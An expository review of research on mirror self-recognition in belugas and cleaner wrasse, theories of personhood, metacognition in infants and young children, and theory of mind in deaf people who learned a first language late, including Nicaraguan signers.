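Belugas are the latest candidates for mirror self-recognition. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, tested four at the New York Aquarium, comparing their behaviour at a mirror and at a transparent surface. A mother and her daughter directed many behaviours at their own bodies in front of the mirror. The mother also passed one of a series of mark tests, but a single success by one whale is weak evidence.

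### The cleaner wrasse

The most disputed results come from the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, gave ten wild-caught wrasse a mirror. Seven attacked their reflection at first, but the attacks stopped within a week. Meanwhile the fish began to act strangely in front of the mirror, for example by swimming upside down. They did not do this when they saw another wrasse through glass.

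The researchers then injected a speck of brown plastic, which looked like a parasite, just under the skin of eight fish. Four of them had it on the throat, where a wrasse can see it only in a mirror. Wrasse have no hands, but they can scrape themselves against rocks. Three of the four scraped their throats, 37 times in all, when they had both a brown mark and a mirror. They never did so when they had no mark, a transparent mark, or a brown mark with the mirror covered. The researchers did not count the fish with marks on their heads, because most of these had scraped their faces before receiving the brown mark.

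In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (2019) doubted that the wrasse had recognised themselves. Many fish scrape themselves, so the behaviour was not specific to mirrors, and a wrasse might have mistaken its reflection for another fish with a parasite. The injected mark might also have itched. Rhesus monkeys, which fail the usual test, have used mirrors to groom around implants in their heads, and de Waal suggested that feeling and seeing something at the same time helps an animal connect the reflection with its own body.

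In 2022 Kohda's group answered with new controls:

| Condition | Fish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brown mark, with a mirror | 14 | All scraped their throats |
| Brown mark, without a mirror | 14 | None scraped |
| Blue or green mark, with a mirror | 6 | None scraped |
| Brown mark injected more deeply | 6 | Scraped about equally with and without a mirror |
| Brown mark, no previous experience of mirrors | 9 | Five scraped within two hours |
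| Brown mark, facing a marked neighbour through glass | 6 | None scraped |

Wrasse whose throats were irritated by deep injections scraped them with or without a mirror, so the ordinary marks probably caused little irritation. Marked fish that saw a marked neighbour did not scrape. This largely answers de Waal, because it means the fish that scraped in front of a mirror were responding to something about the reflection, most likely that it moved as they did.

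*Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (2023) reports that another ten wrasse all passed the mark test. The researchers also showed wrasse photographs, which do not move. After experience with a mirror, the fish attacked photographs of strangers but not of themselves. They also left a picture alone if it combined their own face with a stranger's body, but attacked one that combined their own body with a stranger's face. Fish scraped their throats after seeing a photograph of themselves with a brown mark added, but not after seeing a marked stranger. They seem to have remembered what their own face looked like, whereas leaving their own picture alone might mean only that the face was familiar.

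Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, marked nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror. Six scraped their throats within two hours, the quickest after about half an hour. The researchers concluded that the fish must already have been self-aware. Yet in 2022, when five of nine inexperienced fish did much the same, the group expected critics to use the result against them, because Gallup and Anderson had argued that animals new to mirrors should not pass. Half an hour might be long enough for a fish to learn that the image in the mirror copies its movements. But to learn this, the fish must already keep track of its own movements, which is part of bodily self-awareness.

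### A concept of self, or layers

Gallup concluded that animals that pass the mirror test have a concept of self. He later argued that such animals can also think about their past and future, attribute mental states to others and reflect on death. On this view, which de Waal calls the "Big Bang" theory, only humans and the other great apes have a self-concept.

De Waal thinks that self-awareness develops in layers, like an onion. He points out that animals that fail the mirror test respond to mirrors in different ways. A robin will keep attacking its reflection in a window, whereas some monkeys use mirrors to find hidden food. Female capuchins made eye contact with their own reflection about 38 times as often as with an unfamiliar monkey, so they did not treat it as a stranger.

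These observations fit a layered view of self-awareness better than one in which it appears in a single leap. But de Waal also says that every animal needs a self-concept, since a monkey has to know whether a branch will bear its weight. This uses the term too broadly, because a monkey could allow for its own weight, as part of bodily self-awareness, without being able to think about itself.

If wrasse pass the mirror test, Gallup must either credit a small fish with a concept of self or accept that passing does not show one. Kohda's group accepted the second conclusion in 2019 and argued that researchers should interpret the same result the same way in a fish and an ape. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025) go further in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*. They report that 37 of 38 wrasse have passed with a brown mark, and propose that the early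 ancestors of all vertebrates had "private self-awareness", the psychologist Alain Morin's term for awareness of one's inner life, including emotions and goals.

Their evidence does not support so strong a claim. A remembered image of one's own face shows something that others can see, not an emotion or a goal. And success in a single fish species cannot show whether the ability is ancient or evolved separately in wrasse.

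The researchers who tested wrasse are more persuasive about why animals fail mirror tests. If they had used only blue or green marks, they would have concluded that wrasse cannot recognise themselves. Gorillas avoid looking at each other's faces, which may be why most fail, though Koko, a gorilla raised by people, passed. Dogs take little interest in mirrors but pay more attention to their own urine when someone has added an unfamiliar smell to it. An animal may therefore fail because it relies on another sense, dislikes eye contact or is not interested in the mark.

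### Recognising a body is not thinking about a thought

To pass the mark test, an animal has to connect what it sees in the mirror with its own body. The physicist Ernst Mach at first failed to do this when, as Kaiser recounts, he boarded a bus in Vienna, saw a man in a mirror and thought how shabby the man looked before realising it was himself. That realisation concerned his body, and he could have had it without thinking about his earlier mistake. In the terms used here, "that is my body" is a first-order state, even though it is about oneself.

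The two abilities also occur separately in practice. The best animal evidence of procedural metacognition comes from rhesus monkeys, but they fail the ordinary mark test. Children recognise themselves in mirrors long before they pass tests of understanding false beliefs, and some brain injuries stop adults from recognising their reflection without impairing their understanding of other minds. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary accept that passing does not imply metacognition. Mirror studies therefore provide little evidence about whether reflection needs language, although they show that an animal can recognise its own body without words.

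### Locke's person and the story of a life

In 1694 John Locke defined a person as a thinking creature that can reason, reflect and consider itself "the same thinking thing, in different times and places". This requires much more than recognising one's own body. A woman who remembers being afraid on her first day at school, and thinks of that fear as hers, meets the condition. A chimpanzee that touches a mark on its forehead that it sees in a mirror has shown only that it recognises its body in the present.

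Many philosophers think that people meet Locke's condition by telling stories about themselves. Narrative identity, in DeGrazia's sense, is an awareness of one's life as something like a story, with memories, relationships, values and plans. Dewart's account of self-definition through speech is one version of this idea. Ross (2019), in *Consciousness, language, and the possibility of non-human personhood*, sets out another, drawing on the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jenann Ismael. It runs roughly as follows:

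1. A person can be asked to justify what they do, and can control their behaviour so that it fits the reasons they give.
2. To do this, they must represent themselves as the same agent over time, whose earlier actions help to explain later ones.
3. People build this picture of themselves by exchanging stories and reasons with others.
4. Exchanging stories and reasons requires a public language.

The argument is strong if being a person means being answerable to others, since an animal that cannot understand reasons cannot give them. It is weaker at explaining what makes someone the same individual over time. A man who loses his speech in a stroke can no longer tell his life story, but he may still recognise his wife and regret their last quarrel.

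#### Children's memories

DeGrazia thinks that children usually acquire a narrative identity at three or four, and he remembers part of this change in himself. At three he could say how old he was, but only because he had learned the expected answer. When his sister told him that he had once been one year old, he denied it, then realised that the numbers measured how long he had been alive.

Studies of children suggest that describing a past event depends more on language than remembering it does. In a 2002 study by the psychologists Gabrielle Simcock and Harlene Hayne, two- and three-year-olds played with a machine that seemed to shrink toys. Six months or a year later, the children could recognise pictures of the toys and show how the machine worked. But they described the game using only words they had known when they played it, although they had since learned others that would have helped.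 A later study, however, found that some children could apply new words to old memories.

Keryn Harley and Elaine Reese followed toddlers from the age of about a year and a half. Those who recognised themselves in a mirror earlier went on to say more about past events, and so did those whose mothers talked about the past in more detail. Both links remained after the researchers allowed for the children's general language ability. So a bodily sense of self and practice in conversation both seem to help children talk about their own past. But because the researchers measured memory by what children said, we can't tell from the study how much a less talkative child remembered.

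### Rowlands on persons without reflection

Rowlands accepts Locke's definition of a person but denies that one has to reflect to be a person. He assumes for the sake of argument that animals have no metacognition, and asks what makes a set of thoughts belong to one mind.

Reflection cannot be what unites a mind. Suppose there are four thoughts: that the sky is blue, that it will rain later, that I will take the boat to the island, and that I will go snorkelling early. They might be one person's thoughts or several people's. If a fifth thought, "these are all mine", is supposed to make them one person's, we need to explain why the fifth belongs with the other four, and adding a sixth would only raise the same question again.

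Rowlands thinks that pre-reflective self-awareness can provide the self-awareness that personhood requires, because it is part of each experience and not a further thought about it. Someone looking for a seat sees an empty chair as something to sit on. A chair is something to sit on only for a creature of a certain size and shape with a certain goal, so in seeing it this way the person is already aware of their body and their goal without thinking about either. Animals see things this way too, and Rowlands concludes that many of them are persons.

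His argument against reflection is good, but his positive account is less secure. He says a dog with the thought "this is familiar" is pre-reflectively aware of itself because, if it also had metacognition, it would be bound to have the thought "I have seen this before". But what the dog would think if it had more abilities doesn't obviously show that it is aware of itself now. His account also fits the unity of a mind at one moment better than its unity over years, which was Locke's concern. For example, seeing a chair as a seat does not connect today's experience with last summer's.

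The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker would object that the dog is merely conscious. According to Kaiser, she grants such animals a point of view but holds that conceiving of oneself as oneself requires concepts, which depend on language. Kaiser replies that an experience is always an experience for someone, and that this is already a basic form of self-awareness. Baker and Kaiser could agree about everything a dog feels and does and still disagree about whether to call the dog self-aware.

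### Elephants

Ross asks whether elephants might be persons to a limited extent. They live in close-knit groups, recognise the calls of at least 100 individuals, and communicate by sound, gesture and touch. He thinks researchers have too readily assumed that elephant communication cannot be a language, though he offers no evidence that it is one.

His most striking case comes from the Pilanesberg reserve in South Africa, where managers had introduced young bull elephants without older ones. Between 1992 and 1997 the young bulls killed more than 40 rhinoceroses. When rangers brought in older bulls, the killing stopped. Part of the explanation is hormonal, since the young bulls then spent less time in musth, a state of high sexual arousal and aggression. But they still sometimes entered musth without attacking rhinos, so Ross thinks they also learned restraint from their elders.

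Ross admits that this does not require elephants to have reasons. An old bull that showed annoyance whenever a young one misbehaved could have trained him without meaning to teach him anything. Elephants have no records, art or buildings to preserve what earlier generations learned, and he thinks this is the best reason to doubt that they are persons in the full sense.

Since what elephants lack may lie outside their brains, Ross suggests that they could come much closer to being persons if computers learned to interpret their signals and people could talk with them. Apes that have learned some human language are the nearest existing test of this idea. DeGrazia reports that Koko, the day after biting a companion, signed "SORRY BITE SCRATCH" and "WRONG BITE" and explained that she had been angry. She seems to have begun to give an account of her own conduct, but the evidence comes from people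 who had taught her to sign and had to interpret what she meant.

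## Metacognition in children before and after they learn to speak

Koko's signs about her own behaviour are hard to interpret partly because she never became fluent. Most children become fluent within a few years, so psychologists can compare their behaviour before and after they learn to talk. Babies have some language before they talk, since they hear speech from birth and understand some words months before they say any. But a one-year-old who keeps track of whether she chose correctly can hardly be doing it by talking to herself.

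### Babies who keep searching

Psychologists long thought metacognition appeared late, mostly because they asked children to describe what they knew. As recently as 2012, *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* raised the possibility that only adults have the full ability. Babies cannot describe what they know, but how long they search for something may indicate how confident they are of finding it.

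Goupil and Kouider (2016), in *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, tested 29 babies aged 18 months. An experimenter hid a toy in one of two boxes, drew a curtain for 3 to 12 seconds, and asked the baby to point to the box with the toy. The baby could then reach into the chosen box, but the toy was in a pocket out of reach. Babies searched longer when they had pointed to the right box, although they could not find out whether they were right.

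The babies may have searched longer simply because they remembered the toy better. Goupil and Kouider reply that memories fade, so in that case babies should have searched less after longer delays, and they did not. Search times differed between right and wrong choices only after the 3-second delay, the only delay after which babies pointed more accurately than chance. But with 29 babies and at most eight test trials each, the experiment could easily have missed a modest decline in searching after longer delays.

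In a second experiment, 22 babies of the same age sometimes received a box that only an adult could open. They could ask their parent to open it or reach for the other box. After a short delay, babies were more likely to ask for the box to be opened if they had chosen correctly, and more likely to switch if they had not. So whatever guided their searching also guided a different kind of action. Yet a baby could do this by thinking only about where the biscuit is, just as a monkey might decline a test by thinking only about the screen.

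The brain recordings from younger babies are harder to explain this way. Goupil and Kouider showed 55 babies aged 12 months a face that flashed on the left or right of a screen, with patterns that made it hard to see. If the babies kept looking at the correct side, the face eventually reappeared with music. When the face had lasted at least a fifth of a second, they usually looked at the correct side, and they waited longer after a correct look than after a wrong one. A wrong look also produced a stronger negative wave at the front of the scalp than a correct one.

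Adults produce a similar wave, called the error-related negativity, which peaks about a tenth of a second after a mistake. It took three or four times as long in the babies, probably because their brain connections were still immature. The babies' brains apparently registered the mistake without any feedback, but they could have done this by comparing the movement made with the correct one, without any thought about being wrong. Adults who notice their errors also show a later positive wave. Goupil and Kouider did not find it in the babies, but the babies' further eye movements may have hidden it.

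### Asking a parent for help

Monkeys can decline a test for a smaller reward, but a child can also turn to someone who knows the answer. In *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016) tested 80 children aged 20 months. In some trials the children watched an experimenter hide a toy in one of two boxes, then had to remember where it was for up to 12 seconds. In others a curtain blocked their view, so they could only guess. In two training trials, half the children learned that if they looked at their parent, the parent would push the right box forward. The others had to choose for themselves.

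The children who could ask for help pointed to the right box 66% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. They made fewer wrong choices than the others but about as many right ones, as we would expect if they asked mainly when they would otherwise have been wrong. Those who used the option asked more often when they had not seen the hiding. When they had seen it, they asked more often after longer delays.

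A learned habit is an unlikely explanation, since each child had at most two trials at each level of difficulty and did not ask for help more often as the test went on. Nor did the children look to their parent automatically whenever no answer came to mind, since those in the comparison group who turned to their parents did so no more often on the hard trials.

However, 14 of the 40 children who could ask for help never did, and these children did no better than the comparison group. They also tended to have smaller vocabularies, but this difference could easily be due to chance, or to them understanding the game less well. The researchers excluded another 51 children, 21 of them because they did not point during training.

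Goupil and colleagues argue that the children must have been conscious of their uncertainty because they communicated it, but this goes beyond the evidence. A child who can't find a toy has a reason to turn to the person who got it for her last time, even if she isn't thinking about her own ignorance. Her parent may interpret the look as "I don't know" when she may only be asking for the toy. Children may already be selective about whom they ask before they can talk or point. Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise (2020), in *I don't know but I know who to ask*, report that 12-month-olds seek information from knowledgeable adults.

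### What three-year-olds do and what they say

Two- and three-year-olds look for missing information and decline choices they are unsure about, but they are much worse at saying whether they know something. Psychologists demonstrate this difficulty with the partial ignorance task. A child sees, for example, a lion, a bear and a sheep. The experimenter hides one of them in a box without showing which, and asks whether the child knows what is inside. Children who have no idea what might be in the box correctly say they don't know. But many children under about six who have seen the three animals say they do know, and confidently name one.

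A likely explanation is that young children think they know the answer whenever one comes to mind, such as "lion". To answer correctly, they have to distinguish guessing from knowing, which is close to what declarative metacognition requires.

Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026), in *Three-year-old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, describe an earlier experiment by Kim and others in which three- and four-year-olds could choose whether to tell another person what was in a box. The children did so less often, and made more gestures of uncertainty, when they had only seen the possible contents than when they knew the answer. Yet when the experimenter asked them whether they knew, they said yes.

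Children's eyes can also be a more accurate sign of what they remember than their reports. *Procedural Metacognition and False Belief Understanding in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* describes a memory experiment by Paulus and others. Children aged three and a half reported equal confidence about the items they remembered and those they had forgotten. But when they remembered an item, they looked longer at the high-confidence ratings and their pupils widened.

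Pictures of confident and doubtful people help children express uncertainty. After some training, children aged three to five point to the doubtful person more often when they have misidentified a blurry image. But even this may not require children to think about their own minds, since a child could use the picture to show that the task feels hard.

Children's reports improve around school age. *How much can children see and report about their experience* describes an experiment in which six- to nine-year-olds and adults picked the largest of nine dots and then rated their confidence. The children's ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as the adults' did.

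### Vygotsky on talk that turns inward

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1896–1934) proposed that children learn to direct their own thinking by first talking with others. He held that every higher mental ability appears twice, first between people and then within the child. In *Thought and Language* (1934), he applied this idea to young children's talking aloud to themselves, which psychologists now call private speech.

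The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought children's private speech, or talking aloud to themselves, was immature conversation that disappeared as they learned to consider their listeners. Vygotsky thought it became silent inner speech. He noted that as children grow, their private speech becomes harder for others to follow, while their ordinary speech becomes clearer. He also reported that children talked to themselves much more when his team made a task difficult, for example by leaving out a pencil they needed. In one case, a boy drawing a tram broke his pencil, muttered "It's broken", and painted a tram that had been in an accident.

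If Vygotsky was right, metacognition might develop in the same way. A father asks his daughter, "Are you sure? Have you looked under the bed?" Later she asks herself these questions aloud, and later still, silently. She would then need language to learn to question herself, and perhaps also to do so once she has learned.

The theory explains how people could learn to check their thoughts deliberately, but not where the monitoring comes from. The boy had to notice that his pencil was not working before he said that it was broken. Meyer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with language turning an existing implicit ability into an explicit one. They point out that researchers know little about how children make this transition.

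In *How do we know what we know?*, the philosopher John Dorsch (2026) offers a similar combination. He thinks that feelings of confidence and doubt depend on the body as well as the brain, but that people learn from one another that beliefs can be mistaken and need reasons. For example, when someone points out the post office and a stranger replies, "Are you sure?", the question prompts the person giving directions to assess their own judgement. Davidson also thought that we get the idea of error from other people, but Dorsch allows that our feelings of doubt come first.

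### Confidence that people can share

If monkeys and babies already monitor themselves, it is unclear why people also need to do so explicitly. Shea and colleagues argue that explicit metacognition (their system 2) exists to coordinate different people's minds. Within one brain, system 1 can learn to rely more on sight than on touch when sight is more reliable. But one person's brain has no direct access to the confidence signals in another's.

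Two hikers who disagree about whether a distant animal is a dog or a wolf will do better if they follow whichever of them had the clearer view, so each needs to be able to say how sure they are. According to Shea and colleagues, system 2 selects signals from system 1, makes them available to report, and works out what they mean and what to do about them. It also combines several weak cues into an overall estimate. People can then teach each other what to do when their memory fails. For example, someone who runs out of animals to name can learn to think of farm animals and then pets.

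On this account, explicit metacognition is primarily for telling others about one's own mind, and private reflection came later, as a side effect.

There is good evidence that sharing confidence is useful. Two people who have to agree on what they saw do better if they tell each other how sure they are, and mock jurors take account of a witness's confidence. But an ability can be useful for cooperation without having evolved for it, and Shea and colleagues admit that the evidence for their hypothesis is limited. They suggest testing it by giving people a new task to do together and preventing them from talking about their confidence. If the hypothesis is right, this should harm their performance in a way that preventing them from talking about the task itself would not.

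#### A test with three-year-olds

The account also suggests that children should report their ignorance earlier when someone needs the information. Meyer and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 195 children. In their version of the partial ignorance task, the child's partner had to name the hidden animal to win a sticker, and asked the child for help while the experimenter was away. The child sat either at a clear window in the box or at a side where the animal was blurred or invisible. The table shows how often three-year-olds admitted they did not know.

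| Who asked, and what the child could see when partly ignorant | Child only partly informed | Child could see the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Partner, blurry window (any sign of uncertainty counted) | 84% | 21% |
| Partner, blurry window (only explicit answers counted) | 81% | 2% |
| Partner, solid wall (only explicit answers counted) | 63% | 3% |
| Experimenter, solid wall (only explicit answers counted) | 45% | 5% |

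In two earlier experiments with the standard task, children admitted partial ignorance on only 22% and 30% of trials. Most of the children who admitted it in the new experiments did so when first asked, so they were not just changing their answer because an adult had repeated the question. Three-year-olds can therefore report partial ignorance, at least in favourable conditions.

The evidence that the social setting was responsible is weaker. Children did better with a partner who needed help than with the experimenter (63% against 45%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The game itself may have helped, because the box made it obvious that the animal was visible only some of the time. In the experiments with a partner, the children also learned beforehand that it was acceptable to say they didn't know. In the first experiment that counted only explicit answers, five-year-olds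 admitted ignorance on 61% of trials, less often than three-year-olds. Ability presumably does not decline between those ages, so how children understand the question, or how willing they are to guess, must also affect the results.

### The cultural origins hypothesis

Heyes and colleagues (Cecilia Heyes, Dan Bang, Nicholas Shea, Chris Frith and Stephen Fleming) go further than the two-system model. They propose that people acquire explicit metacognition mainly through cultural learning, in which a learner comes to know something because someone else already knows it. The implicit system provides signals that children gradually learn to use. In particular, they have to learn to do three things:

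- **Discrimination** is telling feelings about one's thinking apart from other feelings. Being afraid of a bear is different from being unsure whether one has seen a bear. A coach who tells a nervous athlete that she is "keyed up", and not unprepared, teaches her to tell excitement from low confidence. Peek-a-boo may do something similar for babies, who are sure of a face when they can see it and unsure when they can't, and who hear different words each time.
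- **Interpretation** is working out what the feelings mean. People tend to think that a statement is true if it is easy to process. But when experimenters give them many easy statements that are false and difficult ones that are true, they learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Schoolchildren similarly learn that an exam question with an obvious answer may be a trap.
- **Broadcasting** is expressing confidence in a way that others understand. If one person says "sure" when they have an 85% chance of being right and another says it at 75%, they will misunderstand each other. Groups that settle on a common way of expressing confidence make better decisions.

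Language makes all three easier, but it may not be essential, since a game can also teach a child through the pattern of events.

Heyes and colleagues also make the stronger claim that cultural selection has improved these skills over generations, though they accept that there is less evidence for this. People who judge their own confidence well help their group make good decisions, and they may also be better teachers, so good ways of thinking could spread without anyone understanding why they work.

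#### Evidence from training and culture

Training can improve metacognition. Pupils who learn to set goals and question themselves do better at reading and mathematics. In an experiment by Carpenter and others, feedback on people's confidence in a perceptual task also made their confidence more accurate in a memory task. Other researchers randomly assigned people to learn mindfulness meditation or to receive advice on nutrition, and the meditators became better at telling when their memories were right.

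These results show that people can improve an ability they already have, but not that they got it from others. A coach can improve a child's running without having taught her to run. A better test, which Heyes and colleagues propose, would be to train some people, have them work with untrained partners on a different task, and see whether the partners improve.

Cultural differences are also hard to interpret. Students in the United States, Australia and New Zealand express more confidence in their decisions than students in Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. The difference might reflect manners, and it does not show who is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The pattern also varies. In *Metacognitive Effort Regulation across Cultures*, Chinese undergraduates were more confident than Israeli undergraduates or members of the public in Europe and North America, and their greater success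 justified that confidence.

Students in Beijing have also judged their perceptual decisions more efficiently than students in London with similar incomes and general intelligence. This finding supports the hypothesis more directly, although it does not show what the Beijing students had learned, or from whom. *Metacognition and mindreading in young children* reports no difference in metacognition between Japanese and German four-year-olds. Cultural differences may take longer to develop, or the tests for young children may be too crude to detect them.

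PsyPost's *metacognitive abilities may be more influenced by environment than genetics* describes a twin study that suggests family environment matters more than genes for metacognition. Heyes and colleagues would expect this, but the effects were modest, and families share much besides what parents teach.

#### Evidence against the hypothesis

In *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?*, Baer, Malik and Odic (2021) tested whether children who are good at learning from others have better metacognition. Across four experiments, 374 children aged four to seven decided which of two girls was better at drawing shapes of the right size, and which one to ask for help. They also chose which of two questions about size they felt more confident answering. Once the researchers allowed for age, children who picked the better teacher were no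 better at picking the question they could answer. The data favoured no link over a link by a factor of about four to six.

This is a problem for the hypothesis, but not a decisive one. Children who can recognize a good teacher may not have been taught by one, and choosing the easier question may depend on the implicit system, which, according to the hypothesis, children do not learn from others.

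Heyes and colleagues also hold that explicit metacognition needs working memory, so another demanding task should interfere with it. Nicholson and colleagues found this interference when people had to name a speaker's emotion. But in *Restricted Access to Working Memory Does Not Prevent Cumulative Score Improvement*, an extra memory load did not reduce how efficiently people's confidence tracked their accuracy. That efficiency was fairly low in every condition, so it may have had little room to fall.

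### Does learning to talk make the difference?

If children learn to monitor themselves by talking about minds, those who talk about minds more should monitor themselves better. In *Two-year-olds' visual exploration of response options during memory decisions predicts metamemory monitoring*, Leckey, Selmeczy and Ghetti (2025) followed children for a year to see what predicted this ability. At the start, 176 children aged 25 to 34 months saw pictures and then picked out the familiar one from each of several pairs. A year later, 157 of them returned for a similar test and rated their confidence in each answer.

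Two-year-olds who looked back and forth between the pictures more often before choosing tended, at three, to be more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Looking back and forth when they didn't have to choose did not predict this, so comparing the pictures seems to have mattered because it was part of making a decision. How often toddlers said "I don't know", according to their parents, did not predict it either, nor did three-year-olds' use of words for mental states or their understanding of other people's minds.

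These results are evidence against the idea that talking about ignorance teaches children to notice it, but the measurements were noisy. As a group, the three-year-olds were no more confident about right answers than about wrong ones, so they showed little ability that could be predicted. The toddlers were also all learning to talk, so the study could not show what would have happened without language.

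Language and mindreading may matter more for what children believe about memory in general. In a study by Lockl and Schneider, children who understood false beliefs better at three knew more at five about how to memorise things. Leckey and colleagues point out that training children to understand other minds has also improved this kind of knowledge. A child could more easily learn from conversation that difficult items need more study than learn from it to notice when they have forgotten a particular picture.

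The results from one-year-olds are good evidence that people do not need to speak to acquire procedural metacognition. They are not evidence about declarative metacognition, since a baby can search longer or register a mistake without judging, "I thought it was in that box." All the infant results are consistent with a theory such as Bermúdez's, which holds that only conscious reflection on thoughts needs language. A counterexample in babies would also be hard to find, because the best evidence that someone has made such a judgement is what the person says.

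Three-year-olds can say "I don't know" fairly soon after they begin to talk. Language may have given them the ability to judge their own ignorance, or only a way to express a judgement they could already make. Vocabulary alone is not enough, since the children in the experiment by Kim and others could answer a question about whether they knew something, but answered it wrongly. But by the time children answer correctly, their memory and attention have also improved, and they have had years of practice with other people. To separate the effect of language from the effect of age, researchers need to study children who grow older without language, such as deaf children who have not yet been exposed to a sign language.

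## People who learned a first language late

At least nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents who do not know a sign language. Such a child may reach adulthood without a full language if they cannot hear speech well enough to learn it and never meet signers. These adults still have families, friends and often jobs, so they show what a human mind can do when it matures without one. A few people in a similar position have learned a language late and tried to describe what their minds were like before.

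### Helen Keller and Ildefonso

The American writer Helen Keller (1880–1968) lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, when, according to The New York Review of Books, she was just beginning to talk. She had almost no language until she was six, when a teacher, Anne Sullivan, began spelling words into her hand. In "Before the Soul Dawn", a chapter of *The World I Live In* (1908), Keller wrote that before Sullivan began teaching her, "I did not know that I am". She described feeling anger, satisfaction and desire without knowing that she knew or wanted anything. Keller said that she began to think when she learned the meanings of "I" and "me".

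This is much what Dewart's theory would predict, but Keller wrote her account two decades later and based it partly on memories of touch and movement, such as never having wrinkled her forehead in thought. Those memories are weak evidence that she had no thoughts. A child who never noticed her own thoughts could not have noticed their absence either, so Keller must have inferred it as an adult. She may also have reflected as a child and forgotten it, since most people remember little from before the age of six.

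Keller's memories also included things other people had told her. In *My Story*, which she wrote at twelve, she says that she noticed nothing in her new home for several days after she was born, which she cannot have remembered. At eleven she wrote a story that closely followed a published one, which she did not remember anyone reading to her.

Helen Keller's childhood behaviour does not fit her later claim that she had "neither will nor intellect". By her own account, she invented signs for bread and ice cream, and once locked her mother in the pantry and enjoyed feeling her pound on the door. She also noticed that other people talked with their mouths instead of using signs. All this took planning and observation, though not necessarily any thought about her own thoughts. She also had some language, since she had heard speech for nineteen months and still used a sound for "water".

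Ildefonso, a Mexican man born deaf, had even less language to start with. Susan Schaller, who gave him that name in *A Man Without Words*, met him in a class for deaf people where she had come to interpret. He was about 27 and knew no sign language, but she found him intelligent and observant. According to Awakin, he had survived by copying other people and had made up his own explanations for what he saw. He must therefore have been thinking about the world, though this doesn't show whether he also thought about his own thinking.

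Schaller asked him, after he had learned to sign, what life without language had been like. She recalled on Radiolab that the closest he came to an answer was that he did not remember and now thought differently. Instead, he took her to meet friends who had no language, so that she could watch them communicate. That he did not describe his earlier life might mean that he had never reflected on his own mind, or that he could not put memories from that time into words, as happened to the children who had played with the toy-shrinking machine.

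These accounts are good evidence that people without a full language can feel, want and plan, but poor evidence about reflection, because the people giving them had already acquired new concepts and had no earlier record to check their memories against.

### Deaf children of signing and hearing parents

To judge "I thought it was in the box, but I was wrong", a person needs the idea that a belief can be false. Most controlled studies of late learners test for this idea, but they ask about other people's beliefs. In one common test, a child finds pencils in a sweet packet and has to say what a friend who has not looked inside will think it contains. The child must also say what they thought before opening it. This second question comes close to testing declarative metacognition, but researchers usually treat it as a check that the child followed the events, and give a single score for both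 answers.

In 1995 the psychologists Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave false-belief tests to 26 deaf Australian children with an average age of ten and a half. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reports that only 35% passed both versions, although hearing children usually pass at four or five. The two children whose deaf parents signed both did well.

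Peterson and Siegal then compared larger groups on three false-belief tests. The 34 late signers, whose parents could hear, passed an average of 1.44 tests. The 11 native signers, who had a deaf signer at home, passed 2.73, and a group of hearing four-year-olds passed 2.52. The native and late signers did not differ significantly in age, non-verbal intelligence or teachers' ratings of their language. So deafness itself does not seem to cause the delay.

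The two groups of signers may still differ in other ways. Native signers are usually deaf for genetic reasons, whereas some late signers lost their hearing through illnesses that can also damage the brain. Meristo and Surian say that no study has separated any effects of such damage from those of missing out on conversation.

Late signers might also fail false-belief tests because they misunderstand the questions. Someone with little practice in talking about minds could take "Where will Sally look?" to mean "Where should Sally look?" Carruthers has defended a version of this explanation. But late signers do badly even on tests that require hardly any language. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) describes studies in which deaf children's vocabulary and grasp of sentences like "She thinks that it is a shoe" predicted their success on such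 tests too.

Meristo and others tested toddlers without asking them questions. Ten hearing toddlers and ten with hearing loss, all about two years old, watched a cartoon cat chase a mouse. When the mouse moved while the cat was away, all the hearing toddlers looked first to where the cat would wrongly expect to find it, but none of the toddlers with hearing loss did. Eight in each group looked to the right place when the cat knew where the mouse was. This seems to rule out misunderstood questions as the cause of the difference, but several similar findings with infants have failed to replicate.

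### A new sign language in Nicaragua

Until the late 1970s Nicaragua had no schools for deaf children. When a school in Managua brought many of them together, it tried to teach them Spanish through lip-reading and finger spelling, but the children invented a sign language while playing together. Researchers call these children the first cohort. A second cohort arrived later, learned the language from them and enriched it, and it came to include more signs for mental states such as knowing and thinking.

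Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, tested members of both cohorts twice, two years apart. In one test, described in Scientific American, a boy leaves the room and his friend moves a toy from under the bed. Participants chose between a picture of the boy returning to look under the bed and one of him looking in the toy's new place. The first cohort, by then adults, used few signs for mental states and mostly failed to show that they understood false beliefs. The second cohort used more of these signs and did better. Signers whose language developed over the two years also improved on the test. Pyers and Senghas conclude that learning language drives this understanding, and that 25 years of social experience cannot replace language learning.

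The improvement is better evidence than the difference between the cohorts, because it is a change within the same people. But it does not show which change came first, since someone who becomes more interested in what others know has a reason to learn the sign for "know". The improvement may also have been limited. Researchers later retested five first-cohort signers on a different false-belief test, which they had first taken ten years earlier, and their scores had not improved.

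Another study suggests that the age at which people learn to sign matters more than which signs they know. Morgan and Kegl (2006), in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, used cartoons to test 22 deaf Nicaraguans aged 7 to 39. In one, a boy fishing has hooked an old boot, and the participant picks a picture of what the boy thinks he has caught. Ten of the 11 who learned to sign before age ten passed, compared with four of the 11 who learned after twelve. When they retold a silent cartoon, both groups mentioned mental states, but the late learners often left out ignorance and deception.

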